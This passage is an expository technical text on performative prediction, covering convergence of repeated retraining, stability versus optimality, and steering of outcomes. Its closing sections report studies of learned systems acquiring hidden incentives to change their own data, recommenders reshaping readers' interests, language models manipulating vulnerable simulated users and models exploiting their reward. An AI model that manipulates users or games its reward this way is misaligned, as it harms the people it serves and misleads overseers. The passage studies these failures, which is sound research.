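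Partial steps do not make retraining settle when b is above 1. Suppose a nightclub's customers like crowds, and the mean number of visitors is −10 + 1.2θ. The fixed point is again 50, but a step of size s now multiplies the error by 1 + 0.2s. This is more than 1 for every positive s, so a smaller step slows the growth of the error but does not stop it.

| Response | Step each week | Forecasts, starting from 60 |
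|---|---|---|
| Café, b = −1.2 | Full | 60, 38, 64.4, 32.7 |
| Café, b = −1.2 | Half | 60, 49, 50.1, 49.99 |
| Nightclub, b = 1.2 | Full | 60, 62, 64.4, 67.3 |
| Nightclub, b = 1.2 | Half | 60, 61, 62.1, 63.3 |

The nightclub's forecast keeps rising until something outside the formula, such as the size of the room, stops it. If the forecast had started at 40, it would have fallen instead.

In *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, Hardt (2026) shows that a company can find the fixed point from two rounds of retraining even if the loop diverges. If the response is linear, each new forecast equals a + b times the previous one. The café's forecasts went from 60 to 38 to 64.4, changing by −22 and then +26.4. Dividing the second change by the first gives b = −1.2. Then a = 38 + 1.2 × 60 = 110, and the fixed point is 110/2.2 = 50. The method also works for the nightclub. But it relies on the response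 being linear and the same every week, so a street festival in the second week would distort the estimate.

### The convergence theorem and its proof

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues gave the general version of this result in 2020. Their theorem requires the loss to be β-jointly smooth, which means that its gradient with respect to the system's parameters changes by at most β per unit of change in either the parameters or the data. It also requires the loss to be γ-strongly convex. As the parameters move away from any point, the loss must rise above its tangent there by at least γ/2 times the squared distance. Finally, the distribution map must be ε-sensitive. If ε is below γ/β, repeated retraining converges to a unique stable system, and each round multiplies the remaining distance by at most

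ρ = εβ/γ.

Mathematicians call this a linear rate. When the loss is half the squared error, β and γ are both 1 and ε is the size of b, so the theorem gives the same limit as the linear case.

The proof compares two deployed systems, θ and θ′, and retrains once from each. Let f(φ) and f′(φ) be the expected losses of a system φ on D(θ) and D(θ′), and let u = G(θ) − G(θ′). The aim is to show that u is small compared with θ − θ′.

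The loss is strongly convex on every case, so its average f is too. Comparing f at G(θ) with its tangent at G(θ′) gives

f(G(θ)) ≥ f(G(θ′)) + u·∇f(G(θ′)) + (γ/2)‖u‖².

Since G(θ) minimises f, strong convexity also gives

f(G(θ′)) ≥ f(G(θ)) + (γ/2)‖u‖².

Adding the two inequalities and cancelling the terms they share leaves

u·∇f(G(θ′)) ≤ −γ‖u‖².

Therefore, on the data from θ, the loss at G(θ′) slopes down towards G(θ), and the slope is steeper the further G(θ′) is from G(θ).

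But G(θ′) is the best system on the data from θ′, so no small move away from it can lower f′. Therefore u·∇f′(G(θ′)) ≥ 0.

The two slopes differ only because the data differ. For one case z, the quantity u·∇ℓ(z; G(θ′)) changes by at most β‖u‖ when z moves by one unit. Turning D(θ′) into D(θ) takes at most ε‖θ − θ′‖ of work in the earth mover's sense. The average can therefore change by at most the product of the two, which gives

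u·∇f(G(θ′)) ≥ −εβ‖u‖‖θ − θ′‖.

Combining this with the earlier bound gives γ‖u‖² ≤ εβ‖u‖‖θ − θ′‖, and dividing by γ‖u‖ gives

‖G(θ) − G(θ′)‖ ≤ ρ‖θ − θ′‖.

If ρ is below 1, retraining brings any two systems closer together. If the first retraining moves the system a distance d, the second moves it at most ρd, the third at most ρ²d, and all the moves after round t add up to at most ρᵗd/(1 − ρ). This total shrinks to zero as t grows, so the system approaches a limit that retraining leaves unchanged. Two different systems cannot both be stable, because retraining would bring them closer together, and it does not move a stable system.

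The number of rounds depends heavily on ρ. Reducing the distance to the stable system by a factor of 1,000 takes at most 10 rounds if ρ is 0.5 and at most 688 if it is 0.99.

A company can use the same sum to check its own retraining. Suppose successive versions differ by 1.0, 0.6 and 0.36, so each change is 0.6 times the last. If ρ is 0.6, the newest version is at most 0.36 × 0.6/0.4 = 0.54 from the stable system. But the observed ratio gives only a lower bound on ρ, just as two releases give only a lower bound on ε, so shrinking changes suggest that retraining will settle but don't prove it. Growing changes show that ρ is above 1, if nothing else changed the data.

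Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues also studied a gradient version, which takes one gradient step on the current data before each release. This is the partial step from the café example. They proved that it converges if ε is below γ/((β + γ)(1 + 1.5ηβ)), where η is the step size. For half the squared error, this limit approaches ½ as the steps shrink, against 1 for full retraining. They left open whether gradient steps need the lower limit or whether it comes from the method of proof. In the linear case it comes from the proof, since small enough steps converge for every b below 1.

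### What goes wrong without each condition

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues gave a counterexample for each condition. In the first two, a single number θ determines a single outcome, y = εθ.

Repeated retraining can fail to settle when the loss is smooth but not strongly convex. An example is the loss βyθ, with θ between −1 and 1. If θ is positive, then so is y, and the loss is lowest at θ = −1. The next round returns to θ = 1, and retraining keeps alternating between the two ends, however small ε is. There is a stable point at θ = 0, but retraining reaches it only by starting there. Adding a penalty of (γ/2)θ² makes the loss strongly convex. The update becomes θ(next) = −(εβ/γ)θ, which converges when the penalty is large enough.

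A loss can also be strongly convex but have a sharp corner, which breaks smoothness. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues used the loss C·max(−1, yθ) + (γ/2)(θ − 1)² with a very large C. If ε = 0.1 and the loop starts at θ = 2, θ jumps to −5, then back to 2, and keeps alternating between them.

Repeated retraining can fail to settle when ε is at or above γ/β, as a linear example shows. Suppose the loss is half the squared error and the outcome is y = 1 + εθ, where θ is the prediction, so that γ/β = 1. At ε = 1, each round of retraining adds 1 to the prediction, and no stable system exists. Above 1, a stable system exists, but retraining moves the predictions away from it unless they start there.

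The last example has no finite ε because people respond to a threshold. Suppose a hospital model predicts the chance θ that a group of patients will be readmitted. Staff arrange follow-up care whenever the prediction is one half or more, and this care always prevents readmission. A prediction of 1 leads to no readmissions, so the retrained model predicts 0. Nobody then gets follow-up care, everyone is readmitted, and the next model predicts 1, so the predictions alternate forever. No stable prediction exists, because any prediction of one half or more produces a readmission rate of 0 and any lower one produces a rate of 1.

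Thresholds like this are common wherever people act on a score. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) mentions Wisconsin's warning system for pupils as a real example, although the jumps researchers estimated there were too small to distinguish from chance.

### A credit simulation

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues tested the theorem on a simulated lender. They took 18,357 people from a public credit dataset, 45% of whom had defaulted, and trained a logistic regression on ten features. Applicants could game three of the features: the share of credit lines in use, the number of open credit lines and the number of real estate loans. After each release, every simulated applicant shifted these three by ε times the model's weights, and the lender retrained the model.

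Full retraining converged within a few rounds when ε was small and diverged when it was large. The gradient version behaved similarly but took longer. Only one of the tested values, ε = 0.01, was below the theoretical limit for full retraining. None was below the limit for the gradient version, which still converged at the smaller values, so convergence can occur above the theorem's limit.

The limit is also very low. The penalty term made γ about 0.054, and β was at least 2, so γ/β was at most about 0.027. The theorem therefore covers only applicants who would move a feature with a weight of 1 by less than a thirtieth of its standard deviation.

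The simulation also left out sampling error, because the researchers treated the dataset as the whole population. Their theorem for finite samples requires ε to be below half the earlier limit, and the number of cases needed per round grows in proportion to 1/(εδ)ᵐ, where δ is the acceptable distance from the stable system and m is the number of dimensions in the data. With ten features and one outcome, m is 11, so halving δ multiplies the number of cases by 2¹¹, or 2,048. The number grows this quickly because the proof requires the sample to resemble the whole distribution, which is much more than the lender needs to fit a model.

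### Neural networks

The theorem doesn't cover neural networks, because their loss isn't convex in their parameters. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel, 2023) avoids this problem by stating the conditions in terms of predictions. Squared error is strongly convex in the prediction even when a neural network produces it, and people respond to a model's predictions rather than its weights.

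Their theorem assumes that systems with similar predictions bring about similar data. The difference between two sets of data is their χ² divergence, which is infinite if one contains cases that the other never does. Repeated retraining converges if √(Cε)·M/γ is below 1. Here ε is the sensitivity measured with this divergence, M is the largest gradient of the loss with respect to the prediction, and C limits how much a release can change the frequency of any kind of case. Averaging the predictions of two allowed networks usually doesn't give the predictions of a third allowed network, and then the theorem guarantees only that retraining ends up in a small neighbourhood of a stable system.

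With half the squared error over d possible answers, γ is 1 and M is at most √d, so the condition becomes Cε < 1/d. Cε must be below 0.5 for a yes-or-no prediction and below 0.00001 for a language model that chooses among 100,000 tokens (pieces of text). Language models are also normally trained with cross-entropy loss, whose gradient with respect to a predicted probability grows without limit as that probability approaches zero.

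Two other conditions would fail for an assistant. New users bring kinds of questions earlier users never asked, which makes the χ² divergence infinite. The theorem also assumes that each retraining finds the best possible network, and training doesn't guarantee that. Mofakhami and colleagues did reach stable classifiers in experiments on real data, but they simulated how the data responded to the classifier and designed that response to meet their conditions. When the classifier rejected a case, a new case replaced it, much as users edit a social media post after a moderation system blocks it.

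### People who respond slowly

All of these results assume that people respond fully to each release before the next one. Brown, Hod and Kalemaj introduced a version with memory, in which the loop has settled only if the system fits the data and the data have stopped changing under that system. According to Farina and Perdomo, the earlier convergence results for this setting also required limits on how strongly the data respond.

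In the café example, retraining can settle more easily if visitors respond slowly. Suppose the mean number of visitors moves halfway each week to the level that the current forecast would eventually produce. If the app retrains every week on the latest visitors, its forecast also moves halfway. As with the half step, the error is multiplied by −0.1 each week, so the loop converges even though b is −1.2.

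Retraining less often removes this benefit. In four weeks the visitors move 15/16 of the way. If the app retrains every fourth week on the latest week's data, each retraining multiplies its error by 1 − (15/16) × 2.2 ≈ −1.06, so the swings grow. A company that waits for its data to settle before retraining could therefore cause the instability it hoped to avoid. For the nightclub, with b above 1, neither schedule converges.

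Hardt also considers responses that change over time for other reasons, such as the seasons. If the feedback stays weak enough in every round, the effect of the starting system fades. If the environment settles, so does the system, and if it repeats a yearly cycle, the system does too. If the environment changes irregularly, there may be no single stable system.

### Choosing between versions at random

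When people respond strongly, finding a single stable system may be impractical even if one exists. Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, proved that once ρ is even slightly above 1, finding one is as hard as computing a Nash equilibrium of a general game. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player would gain by changing only their own, and nobody knows an efficient way to compute one in general. The hardness result holds even when the loss is quadratic and the data shift linearly. They also proved that in some cases any method needs exponentially many retrainings.

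This doesn't contradict Hardt's two-round method for the café. If the shift is linear and the parameters have no limits, the problem is a system of linear equations. It becomes difficult when many parameters affect one another's data and each has to stay within a range.

Farina and Perdomo showed that the problem becomes much easier if the company keeps several versions and picks one at random for each prediction. Such a mixture is stable if no single system would have had a lower average loss on the data the mixture produces. They proved that, for convex losses, ordinary learning methods find stable mixtures however people respond, even when responses jump at a threshold. Perdomo had proved a similar result in 2025 for predictions that change outcomes but not people's features.

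The proof uses regret, which is the total loss of a sequence of deployed systems minus the total loss that the best single system would have had on the same cases. Several standard methods keep regret growing more slowly than the number of rounds, T, even if an opponent chooses each case after seeing the deployed system, so the result holds however people respond. Suppose the company deploys T systems one after another and sees one case from each. Their average loss exceeds that of the best single system by regret divided by T, which shrinks towards zero as T grows. If the company picks one of the T systems at random for each prediction, the expected loss is the average of each system's loss on the data its own deployment produces. The cases the company saw give an unbiased estimate of that average, so the mixture is stable up to regret divided by T.

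Farina and Perdomo apply this to the threshold example, with the hospital now retraining on all the data collected so far instead of only the latest data. Starting from 1, its predictions are 1, 0, ½, ⅓, ½, ⅖, ½ and so on, approaching ½. The outcomes are half zeros and half ones, so the best single prediction for them is ½, with an average squared error of ¼. The mixture is stable because its average error also approaches ¼. A coin flip between predictions of 0 and 1 would not be stable, because it would be wrong every time and have an average error of 1, while a prediction of ½ would have had an average error of ¼ on the same outcomes.

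If gradients and the range of the parameters are both at most 1, gradient descent on a convex loss needs about 22,500 releases to guarantee a gap of at most 0.01 from stability. If the loss is also strongly convex with γ = 1, retraining on all past data needs about 340 releases for the same guarantee.

A large social media platform might collect hundreds of thousands of cases a day but release a new model only a few dozen times a year. In *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) therefore sought a method that needs as few releases as possible. The average gradient after each release shows which part of the remaining parameter space the method can discard. Once the remaining region is small enough, the method uses the recorded gradients to calculate the probability of using each version, with no further releases. It needs roughly d·log(1/α)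 releases, where d is the number of parameters and α the acceptable gap. With ten parameters and a gap of 0.001, this is on the order of 70 releases, or two to three years at 30 a year. Farina and Perdomo also proved that no method can use far fewer releases when the required gap is below 1/d. The number of cases needed per release hardly grows with the number of parameters.

For a system with a billion parameters, this method would need billions of releases. The earlier gradient method would be the better choice because the number of releases it needs doesn't depend directly on the number of parameters, but 22,500 releases would still be infeasible.

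A mixture may also fail to be stable if the loss isn't convex. Suppose θ lies between 0 and 1, people do exactly what the model predicts, so the outcome z equals θ, and the loss is 1 − (z − θ)². The mixture's loss is always 1. But for any mixture, either θ = 0 or θ = 1 would have had a loss at least ¼ lower on the same outcomes. The guarantee doesn't extend to neural networks, because their loss isn't convex in their parameters.

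An assistant that people use every day poses another difficulty, because the proof assumes that each case comes from the data that one particular version brings about. If each answer came from a randomly chosen version, users would form habits from the whole mixture, and how carefully they checked an answer would depend on the errors they had seen from every version. The company could instead give each user one version for several months, but that would take even longer.

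When ρ is 1 or less, the company can replace the mixture with a single system. Farina and Perdomo showed that averaging the parameters in a mixture found by their second method gives a stable system. This covers the boundary case ρ = 1, where the 2020 theorem gives no guarantee.

### What survives retraining

Hardt takes a different approach to strong responses, by assuming that part of the outcome doesn't depend on the model. For a video platform, the time that people spend watching a video might be

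a·s(x) + b·f(x) on average,

where s(x) is something fixed about the video, such as its quality, and f(x) is the watch time that the platform predicts. The prediction matters because the platform shows videos with high predictions more prominently. Hardt adds a penalty of δ times the squared prediction to the squared-error loss. Retraining then gives f(next) = (a·s + b·f)/(1 + δ), which converges exactly when the size of b is below 1 + δ. It settles on

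f = a·s/(1 + δ − b),

which is proportional to s.

Suppose the fixed parts of two videos are worth 1 and 2 minutes, and each predicted minute adds 9 minutes of watching. Without a penalty, each round would multiply the error by 9. With a penalty of δ = 18, the multiplier is 9/19, or about 0.47, and the predictions settle at 0.1 and 0.2 minutes. People watch for 1.9 and 3.8 minutes, 19 times the predictions, but the ranking is correct. Hardt shows that a platform that needs only the ranking can instead rescale its predictions to a fixed overall size after each round. This works for any positive b, though convergence is slow when b is much larger than a.

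Hardt concludes that if a click depends 90% on where the platform shows an item and 10% on its quality, repeated retraining will eventually settle on quality. With b = 0.9 and no penalty, however, 35% of the original error remains after ten rounds. The conclusion also assumes that the model influences every item equally strongly. Suppose two videos have the same stable signal, s = 1 minute, but b is 0.5 for one and 0.8 for the other. Without a penalty, the predictions settle at 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2 minutes and 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 minutes. The platform then ranks the second video higher only because people respond more to its promotion. Hardt allows for such differences and notes that the result then need not be proportional to the stable signal. Besides quality, s includes anything else that draws people to a video regardless of the model, such as a misleading title.

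The same idea applies to language models trained partly on text written by earlier models. Suppose a share λ of each new model's training text comes from the previous model and the rest from people. If each model fits this mixture perfectly, its distance from human writing is multiplied by λ each round. Even if 90% of the text comes from the previous model, the distance halves in about seven rounds. If all of the text comes from the previous model, the distance never shrinks.

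Companies often keep old training data, which slows this down. Hardt shows that if each round adds one part human text and nine parts generated text to a growing pool, the distance falls in proportion to t^(−0.1), where t is the number of rounds. Halving the distance then takes about 1,000 times as many rounds.

These results assume unlimited data, a perfect fit and the same human text distribution in every round. Real models learn from finite samples, and Hardt cites work in which models trained repeatedly on generated text lost rare kinds of text or degraded in other ways. Deployed models may also change the human text. If people start to write more like an assistant, the text that should anchor the training is itself shaped by deployment. A company could keep some text from before the first release, but that text would become less and less relevant to current events and questions.

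### Checking a large system directly

Every guarantee for repeated retraining assumes that each round minimises the same loss over the same set of systems. Companies that build large models often change the architecture, data sources and training method from one version to the next, so G changes too. A sequence of such versions can look unstable even if users no longer change their behaviour in response, or look stable because two changes cancel out.

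The company can still measure how close a deployed model is to stability. It can collect data after a release, divide them at random into two parts, refit the same kind of model on one part and compare it with the deployed model on the other. If the deployed model has a loss of 0.300 and the refitted one 0.296, the deployed model is within about 0.004 of stability, though a better training method might find a larger improvement. This test works for neural networks and needs no estimate of ε. The company should repeat it after several months, because users may still be adjusting to the release.

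A small gap doesn't show that retraining would converge from a different starting model, or that it would return to this one after a disturbance. The nightclub's forecast of 50 visitors fits the data it produces perfectly, but retraining from a forecast of 51 would move further away from 50. To test for a return, the company can release a slightly different version to some users, refit it on their data and check whether the result moves back towards the deployed model.

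The published error rate from the start of this section would pass both tests at 7.5%, with one answer in ten still wrong.

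## Judging whether the settled system is a good one

A stable system is the best one for the data it brings about, but another system might do better on the data it would itself bring about. A system is performatively optimal if it has the lowest performative risk of all the systems the company could deploy. The company can check stability with one release, but to check optimality it would have to know how people would respond to every other system.

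Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues illustrate the difference with biased coins. Each coin carries a mark X, which is 1 if the coin favours heads and −1 if it favours tails. A forecaster announces that the chance of heads is ½ + θX, and the loss is the squared error. The coin then lands heads with chance ½ + μX + εθX, so it leans a little further in the direction of the forecast. The performative risk works out as

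PR(θ) = ¼ − 2μθ + (1 − 2ε)θ².

An ordinary fit to data from before the forecasts gives θ = μ. Retraining settles at μ/(1 − ε), and the risk is lowest at μ/(1 − 2ε). The table uses μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.1, and its percentages are for a coin that favours heads.

| System | θ | Forecast | Actual chance | Performative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fit | 0.200 | 70.0% | 72.0% | 0.2020 |
| Stable | 0.222 | 72.2% | 72.2% | 0.2006 |
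| Optimal | 0.250 | 75.0% | 72.5% | 0.2000 |

The stable forecast is exactly right. The optimal forecast is 2.5 points too high but has a lower loss, because it pushes the coins further from 50% and so makes them easier to predict.

An optimal system can exist where no stable one does, as in the earlier example of the hospital that arranges follow-up care whenever the predicted chance of readmission is ½ or more. The optimal prediction there is ½, which means everyone gets care, nobody is readmitted, and the squared error is ¼.

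### How far apart the two can be

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues proved that every stable system lies within a distance of 2Lε/γ of every optimal one. As before, L is the most the loss can change per unit of change in the data, and γ measures how strongly convex the loss is.

To prove the bound, let d be the distance between a stable system and an optimal one. The stable system has the lowest loss on the data it produces, so by strong convexity the optimal system's loss on that data is higher by at least γd²/2. Moving to the data the optimal system produces can lower the optimal system's loss by at most Lεd. By definition, the optimal system's loss on its own data can't exceed the stable system's loss on its own data. So γd²/2 is at most Lεd, and d is at most 2Lε/γ.

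For the coins, with θ between 0 and 1, both L and γ are 2, so the bound is 0.2. The actual distance is 0.028. The argument holds even if retraining doesn't converge, but it requires strong convexity, so it doesn't cover neural networks. The bound is also of little use when L is large.

### When retraining makes the system worse

Suppose that θ lies between −1 and 1, the loss is θ²/2 − zθ, and releasing θ makes z = 0.75θ. For positive θ, this could describe a shop that gives a product a share θ of a shelf. Demand is z, revenue is zθ and the cost is θ²/2, so a negative loss is a profit. The shop starts by giving the product the whole shelf, then repeatedly checks demand and resets the share to whatever would have been best for that demand.

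| Share of shelf, θ | Loss after release | Refitted share | Refitted share's loss on the same data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.25 | 0.75 | −0.28 |
| 0.75 | −0.14 | 0.56 | −0.16 |
| 0.56 | −0.08 | 0.42 | −0.09 |

Each new share has a lower loss than the old one on current data, but a higher loss once the shop adopts it. The share shrinks towards 0, the only stable point. The performative risk is θ²/2 − 0.75θ² = −0.25θ², so a share of 0 is the worst choice available, with a loss of 0, and giving the product the whole shelf would have been optimal.

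This is a case of a general result in *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021), which uses the loss γθ²/2 − βzθ with z = εθ. The performative risk is then (γ/2 − εβ)θ². Retraining converges to 0 whenever ε is below γ/β, but 0 is the point of highest risk whenever ε is above γ/(2β). Between those two values, retraining meets the conditions of the convergence theorem and still ends at the worst system. In the shop, β and γ are both 1, so this happens when ε is between 0.5 and 1. At ε = 0.4, retraining would lead to the best system. At ε = 1.5, it would move away from 0 until it reached the edge of the allowed values of θ, which is optimal. The distance bound can't be used to detect the problem, because at ε = 0.75 it is 1.5, and no system is more than 1 away from the stable point.

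Miller and colleagues also worked out conditions under which a company can find the optimum by small steps. The first, called mixture dominance, concerns a system whose parameters are a weighted average of two others'. Any given system's expected loss must be no higher on the data that results from releasing the averaged system than on data pooled from the two original systems in the same proportions. If this holds and ε is below γ/(2β), the performative risk is strongly convex, so it has a single lowest point and every step downhill leads towards it.

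If predictions only shift an outcome up or down by an amount linear in θ, and the loss is the squared error, the performative risk is convex for any strength of response ε. The café's visitor numbers respond this way. Weekly retraining made the forecasts swing ever more widely, but an app that tried slightly higher and lower forecasts and kept whichever had the smaller error would have reached 50.

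Such a search is slow because each trial requires a release. Miller and colleagues compared methods on the simulated lender whose applicants game their features. Fitting a formula for the response and then computing the best system took a few thousand samples, while a search without a formula hadn't fully converged after a million. Even when the response was very weak (ε = 0.0001), both methods were clearly more accurate than two forms of retraining. The simulated response had exactly the form the formula assumed, but real applicants' behaviour would not.

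### Lower loss through more predictable people

Performative risk can fall through learning or through steering. A stable system already has the lowest loss on its current data, so any further reduction has to come from steering. In the coin example, moving from the stable forecast to the optimal one raises the loss on current data by 0.0008, and the resulting change in the coins lowers the loss by 0.0014.

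Tsoy, Kirev and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impact of Performative Risk Minimization for Binary Random Variables*, explain which way the steering goes. For a yes-or-no outcome, the expected squared error is

(prediction − chance)² + chance × (1 − chance).

The second term is the uncertainty that remains even for someone who knows the true chance. It is largest when the chance is 50% and zero when it is 0% or 100%. A company that ignores people's response can reduce only the error term, but one that accounts for the response can also reduce the uncertainty by pushing the chance towards 0% or 100%.

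In their model, the new chance is a weighted average of the prediction and what the chance would otherwise have been. If the chance would have been 60% and the prediction has a weight of 0.3, an honest prediction of 60% comes true, with a loss of 0.24. The optimal prediction is 67.5%, which raises the chance to about 62% and lowers the loss to 0.238. At a weight of 0.5, the optimal prediction is 100%, and the chance rises to 80%. If people instead move away from predictions, optimising lowers the chance less than ignoring the response does. At the same strength of 0.3, a prediction of 60% would lower the chance to 54%, whereas the optimal prediction of 54.4% would lower it only to 55.7%.

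Replacing the settled prediction with the one that minimizes loss can help or hurt people, depending on whether the settled prediction is nearer 0% or 100%. Suppose a lender predicts the default rate θ for each of two groups and sets interest rates accordingly, which makes the true default rate 0.06 + 0.4θ in the safer group and 0.36 + 0.4θ in the riskier one. Retraining settles on correct predictions of 10% and 60%. The loss-minimizing prediction for the safer group is 0%, which gets them cheaper loans, lowers defaults to 6% and reduces the loss from 0.09 to 0.06. For the riskier group it is 80%, which raises defaults to 68% but still reduces the loss, from 0.24 to 0.232.

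Miller and colleagues give an extreme example. Suppose that pupils' marks average whatever their school predicts, and that the spread of the marks is proportional to the average. Every prediction is then stable, but the optimal one is zero for everyone, because every pupil then gets zero and the prediction is perfect.

### Predictions that match the outcomes perfectly

A company might try to avoid steering by asking only that its predictions be right. Perdomo showed in 2025 that such predictions are always achievable, in a strong sense, when predictions affect outcomes but not people's features. A forecaster who randomises a little can efficiently find predictions that match the outcomes on average, overall and within each group in a chosen list, however people respond. No test in a chosen collection can then distinguish the real outcomes from ones generated by the predictions.

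Such predictions can still be useless. In Perdomo's counterexample, the chance of a yes is one percentage point above the prediction if the prediction is 50% or less, and one point below it otherwise. A forecaster who flips a coin between predicting 50% and just above 50% will see a yes about half the time, and the forecasts will pass every continuous test. Their average squared error is about 0.25, the worst any predictor can get here. A forecaster who always predicted 0%, or always predicted 100%, would get only 0.01.

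If the outcome were graduation, almost nobody would graduate under the prediction of 0%, and almost everybody would under the prediction of 100%. The two predictions have the same performative risk, so someone has to choose between them on other grounds. Perdomo also proved that, for yes-or-no outcomes and squared error, predictions that pass a suitable set of such tests are performatively stable. Passing the tests therefore has the same weakness as stability, because it doesn't involve comparing the data with what another predictor would have produced.

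### Is steering the purpose or the problem?

Perdomo concludes that a good predictor has to influence what it predicts, since people usually predict social outcomes in order to change them. The collision warning is the clearest example, because it would be worthless if it left drivers' behaviour unchanged. Krueger and colleagues accept this, but they regard it as cheating when a news recommender becomes more accurate by changing its readers' interests, because its makers wanted it to predict the interests readers already had.

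The loss can't distinguish these cases. To judge the warning, its makers need to compare its users' crashes with those of similar drivers who don't have it. To judge the recommender, they need to know what its readers would have been interested in without it, and whether the readers would endorse the change. A record of predictions and outcomes doesn't show whether the system met its goal or what would have happened without it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give a related example from lending, where a default costs the lender money and also impoverishes the borrower, but the usual training objective leaves out the borrower's harm.

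Miller and colleagues suggest adding whatever the loss leaves out, such as a penalty for a high default rate. If the lender adds half the default rate to its loss for the riskier group, the optimal prediction falls from 80% to 30%, and defaults fall from 68% to 48%. Retraining would still settle on 60%, because it compares systems on existing data, where the default rate is the same for all of them and the penalty doesn't affect the comparison. A company that relies on retraining will therefore get the same system whether or not it adds its goal to the loss.

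The new prediction is also false, because 48% of the group default, not 30%. Zezulka and Genin (2025), in *Prediction, Performativity, and Potential Outcomes*, object to this kind of steering. They imagine modellers who mark unemployed women as lower-risk than they are so that caseworkers will send them on training courses. The caseworkers eventually notice the shift in scores, stop trusting them and start to second-guess them, which changes the response the modellers relied on. Whoever sets the penalty also settles a political question, such as whether training should go to the people who need it most or to those who would gain most. Officials who disagree about that can't use the scores to debate it.

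They object equally to predictions that merely come true. One of their examples is a model that predicted the risk of dying from pneumonia. It rated patients with asthma as low-risk because hospitals had always sent them straight to intensive care. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that 5% of these patients die if admitted and 20% if sent home, and that doctors admit a share equal to four times the predicted risk. A prediction of 12.5% leads them to admit half the patients, and 12.5% die. The prediction is correct and stable, but admitting everyone would have saved another 7.5% of the patients.

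Zezulka and Genin propose predicting the outcome under each available action. The doctor would see a risk of 5% if the patient is admitted and 20% if sent home, and would admit the patient. Both predictions stay true whatever the doctor decides, as long as they affect patients only through the decision to admit. That condition would fail if, say, staff became complacent about patients with good forecasts. A collision warning similarly tells drivers what will happen if they don't brake. It changes their behaviour by giving them true information, whereas the scores would change the caseworkers' behaviour by misleading them.

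*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) supports this approach. It proves that a single round of retraining gives a forecast that is both stable and optimal if the forecast is conditional on the action taken. The theorem measures loss as the distance between the forecast and the true distribution of outcomes, leaving out the uncertainty in the outcomes themselves, so the forecaster gains nothing by making people more predictable. The practical difficulty is estimating outcomes under actions that doctors have rarely taken, such as sending asthmatic patients home.

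A company may also change its goal. Kim and Perdomo (2022), in *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity*, point out that the usual formulation fixes the loss, so trying a different one means starting the training again. According to Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, Kim and Perdomo's remedy is to learn a single model of how outcomes depend on predictions, which is good enough to pick the best system for any loss in a chosen family. Learning this model requires data from a period when the predictions were partly random.

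### Training that finds the steering by itself

A system can learn to steer people without anyone intending it. Whether it does depends partly on how far ahead its training counts results. In another version of Tsoy's model, people respond only after the company has measured its loss. If the company counts only that period's loss, its best prediction is the true chance, 60%. If it also counts the next period's loss, at 90% of its value, its best opening prediction is 62.9% (with a response of 0.3), because people's response makes the next period easier to predict.

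Krueger and colleagues tested whether ordinary training methods pick up such incentives. They call deployment-induced shift "auto-induced distributional shift", and they call the incentive to cause it "hidden" if the algorithm learns as though the incentive were not there. They built small tasks, called unit tests, where a learner can improve its score either as intended or by causing a shift.

The prediction test has two targets, both random numbers that average zero, so the intended answer is to predict zero for both. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for one target, the other target stops varying on the next step and becomes easy to predict. A prediction just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the current squared error, but if the other target has a variance of 1, it reduces the next step's error by 1. Plain gradient descent passed the test because it changes each prediction only to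 reduce the current error, and predicting above 0.5 always increases that error.

Adding population-based training, a common method for tuning learning rates and other settings, changed the result. The method trains many learners in parallel and, at fixed intervals, replaces the worst-scoring 20% with copies of the best 20% and randomly alters all the learners' settings. Learners that happen to predict above 0.5 make their own later task easier, so they score well and get copied. With large populations, the learners often failed the test, although the loss function was the same as before.

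The other test was a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers the agent's reward by half a point now and raises it by a full point on the next step. The researchers rewarded the agent only for the present step, so it should have defected every time. Without population-based training, agents almost always did, but many agents trained with it learned to cooperate. Even without this outer loop of selection, Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, cooperated 80–90% of the time in three of five runs. An agent that is cooperating now has usually just cooperated, so cooperation tends to coincide with high rewards and Q-learning overestimates its value.

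The remedy they tried, context swapping, rotates the learners through separate copies of the task. A learner that gives up accuracy now leaves the easier task to whichever learner arrives next, so it gains no advantage when population-based training selects among them. With context swapping, the failure rate in both tests fell nearly to the rate without population-based training, except in small populations with frequent selection, where agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

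The next experiment simulated a news site. A recommender chose which type of article to put at the top for each reader and learned from what the reader clicked. Seeing a topic at the top always increased a reader's interest in it, and readers came back more or less often depending on how much the top article interested them. Over 20 paired runs, population-based training made the recommender more accurate, and sooner. It also changed readers' interests faster and further, and changed the mix of readers faster. In most runs, a single type of reader made up almost the whole audience after a few hundred steps. Among recommenders with the same accuracy, those with population-based training had caused more change above about 60% accuracy and less below it.

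Context swapping did not work well here, possibly because it removes one learner's advantage over another, while every recommender in the rotation was changing the readers just by recommending things.

The simulation is a toy with the shifts built in, so it can't show how much real recommenders change their readers. It does show that the training method can matter as much as the loss. A company that releases several versions, waits a month and keeps those with the best metrics selects much as population-based training does, even if each version learns only from immediate clicks.

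### When the system changes what people want

Accuracy can rise this way without the system learning anything about its users. Suppose a viewer picks cooking videos 60% of the time. A recommender that always guesses cooking is right 60% of the time. If months of cooking recommendations lead the viewer to pick cooking videos 80% of the time, the same guess is right 80% of the time.

Systems that learn from people's judgements can also score well by changing what people prefer, which can be easier than satisfying their existing preferences. Williams and Carroll's language models, which learned to manipulate vulnerable simulated users, illustrate this risk. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner also cite 2024 work by Pan and co-authors, in which feedback from deployment encouraged generative models to exploit their reward, causing harm that accuracy tests did not reveal.

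Training a system to keep everyone's preferences fixed would be a mistake too. Krueger and colleagues note that people change their minds for good reasons, such as new evidence or a better argument. They would rather remove the system's incentive to change people's preferences than add an incentive to preserve them. But a recommender without that incentive can still narrow its readers' interests by accident.

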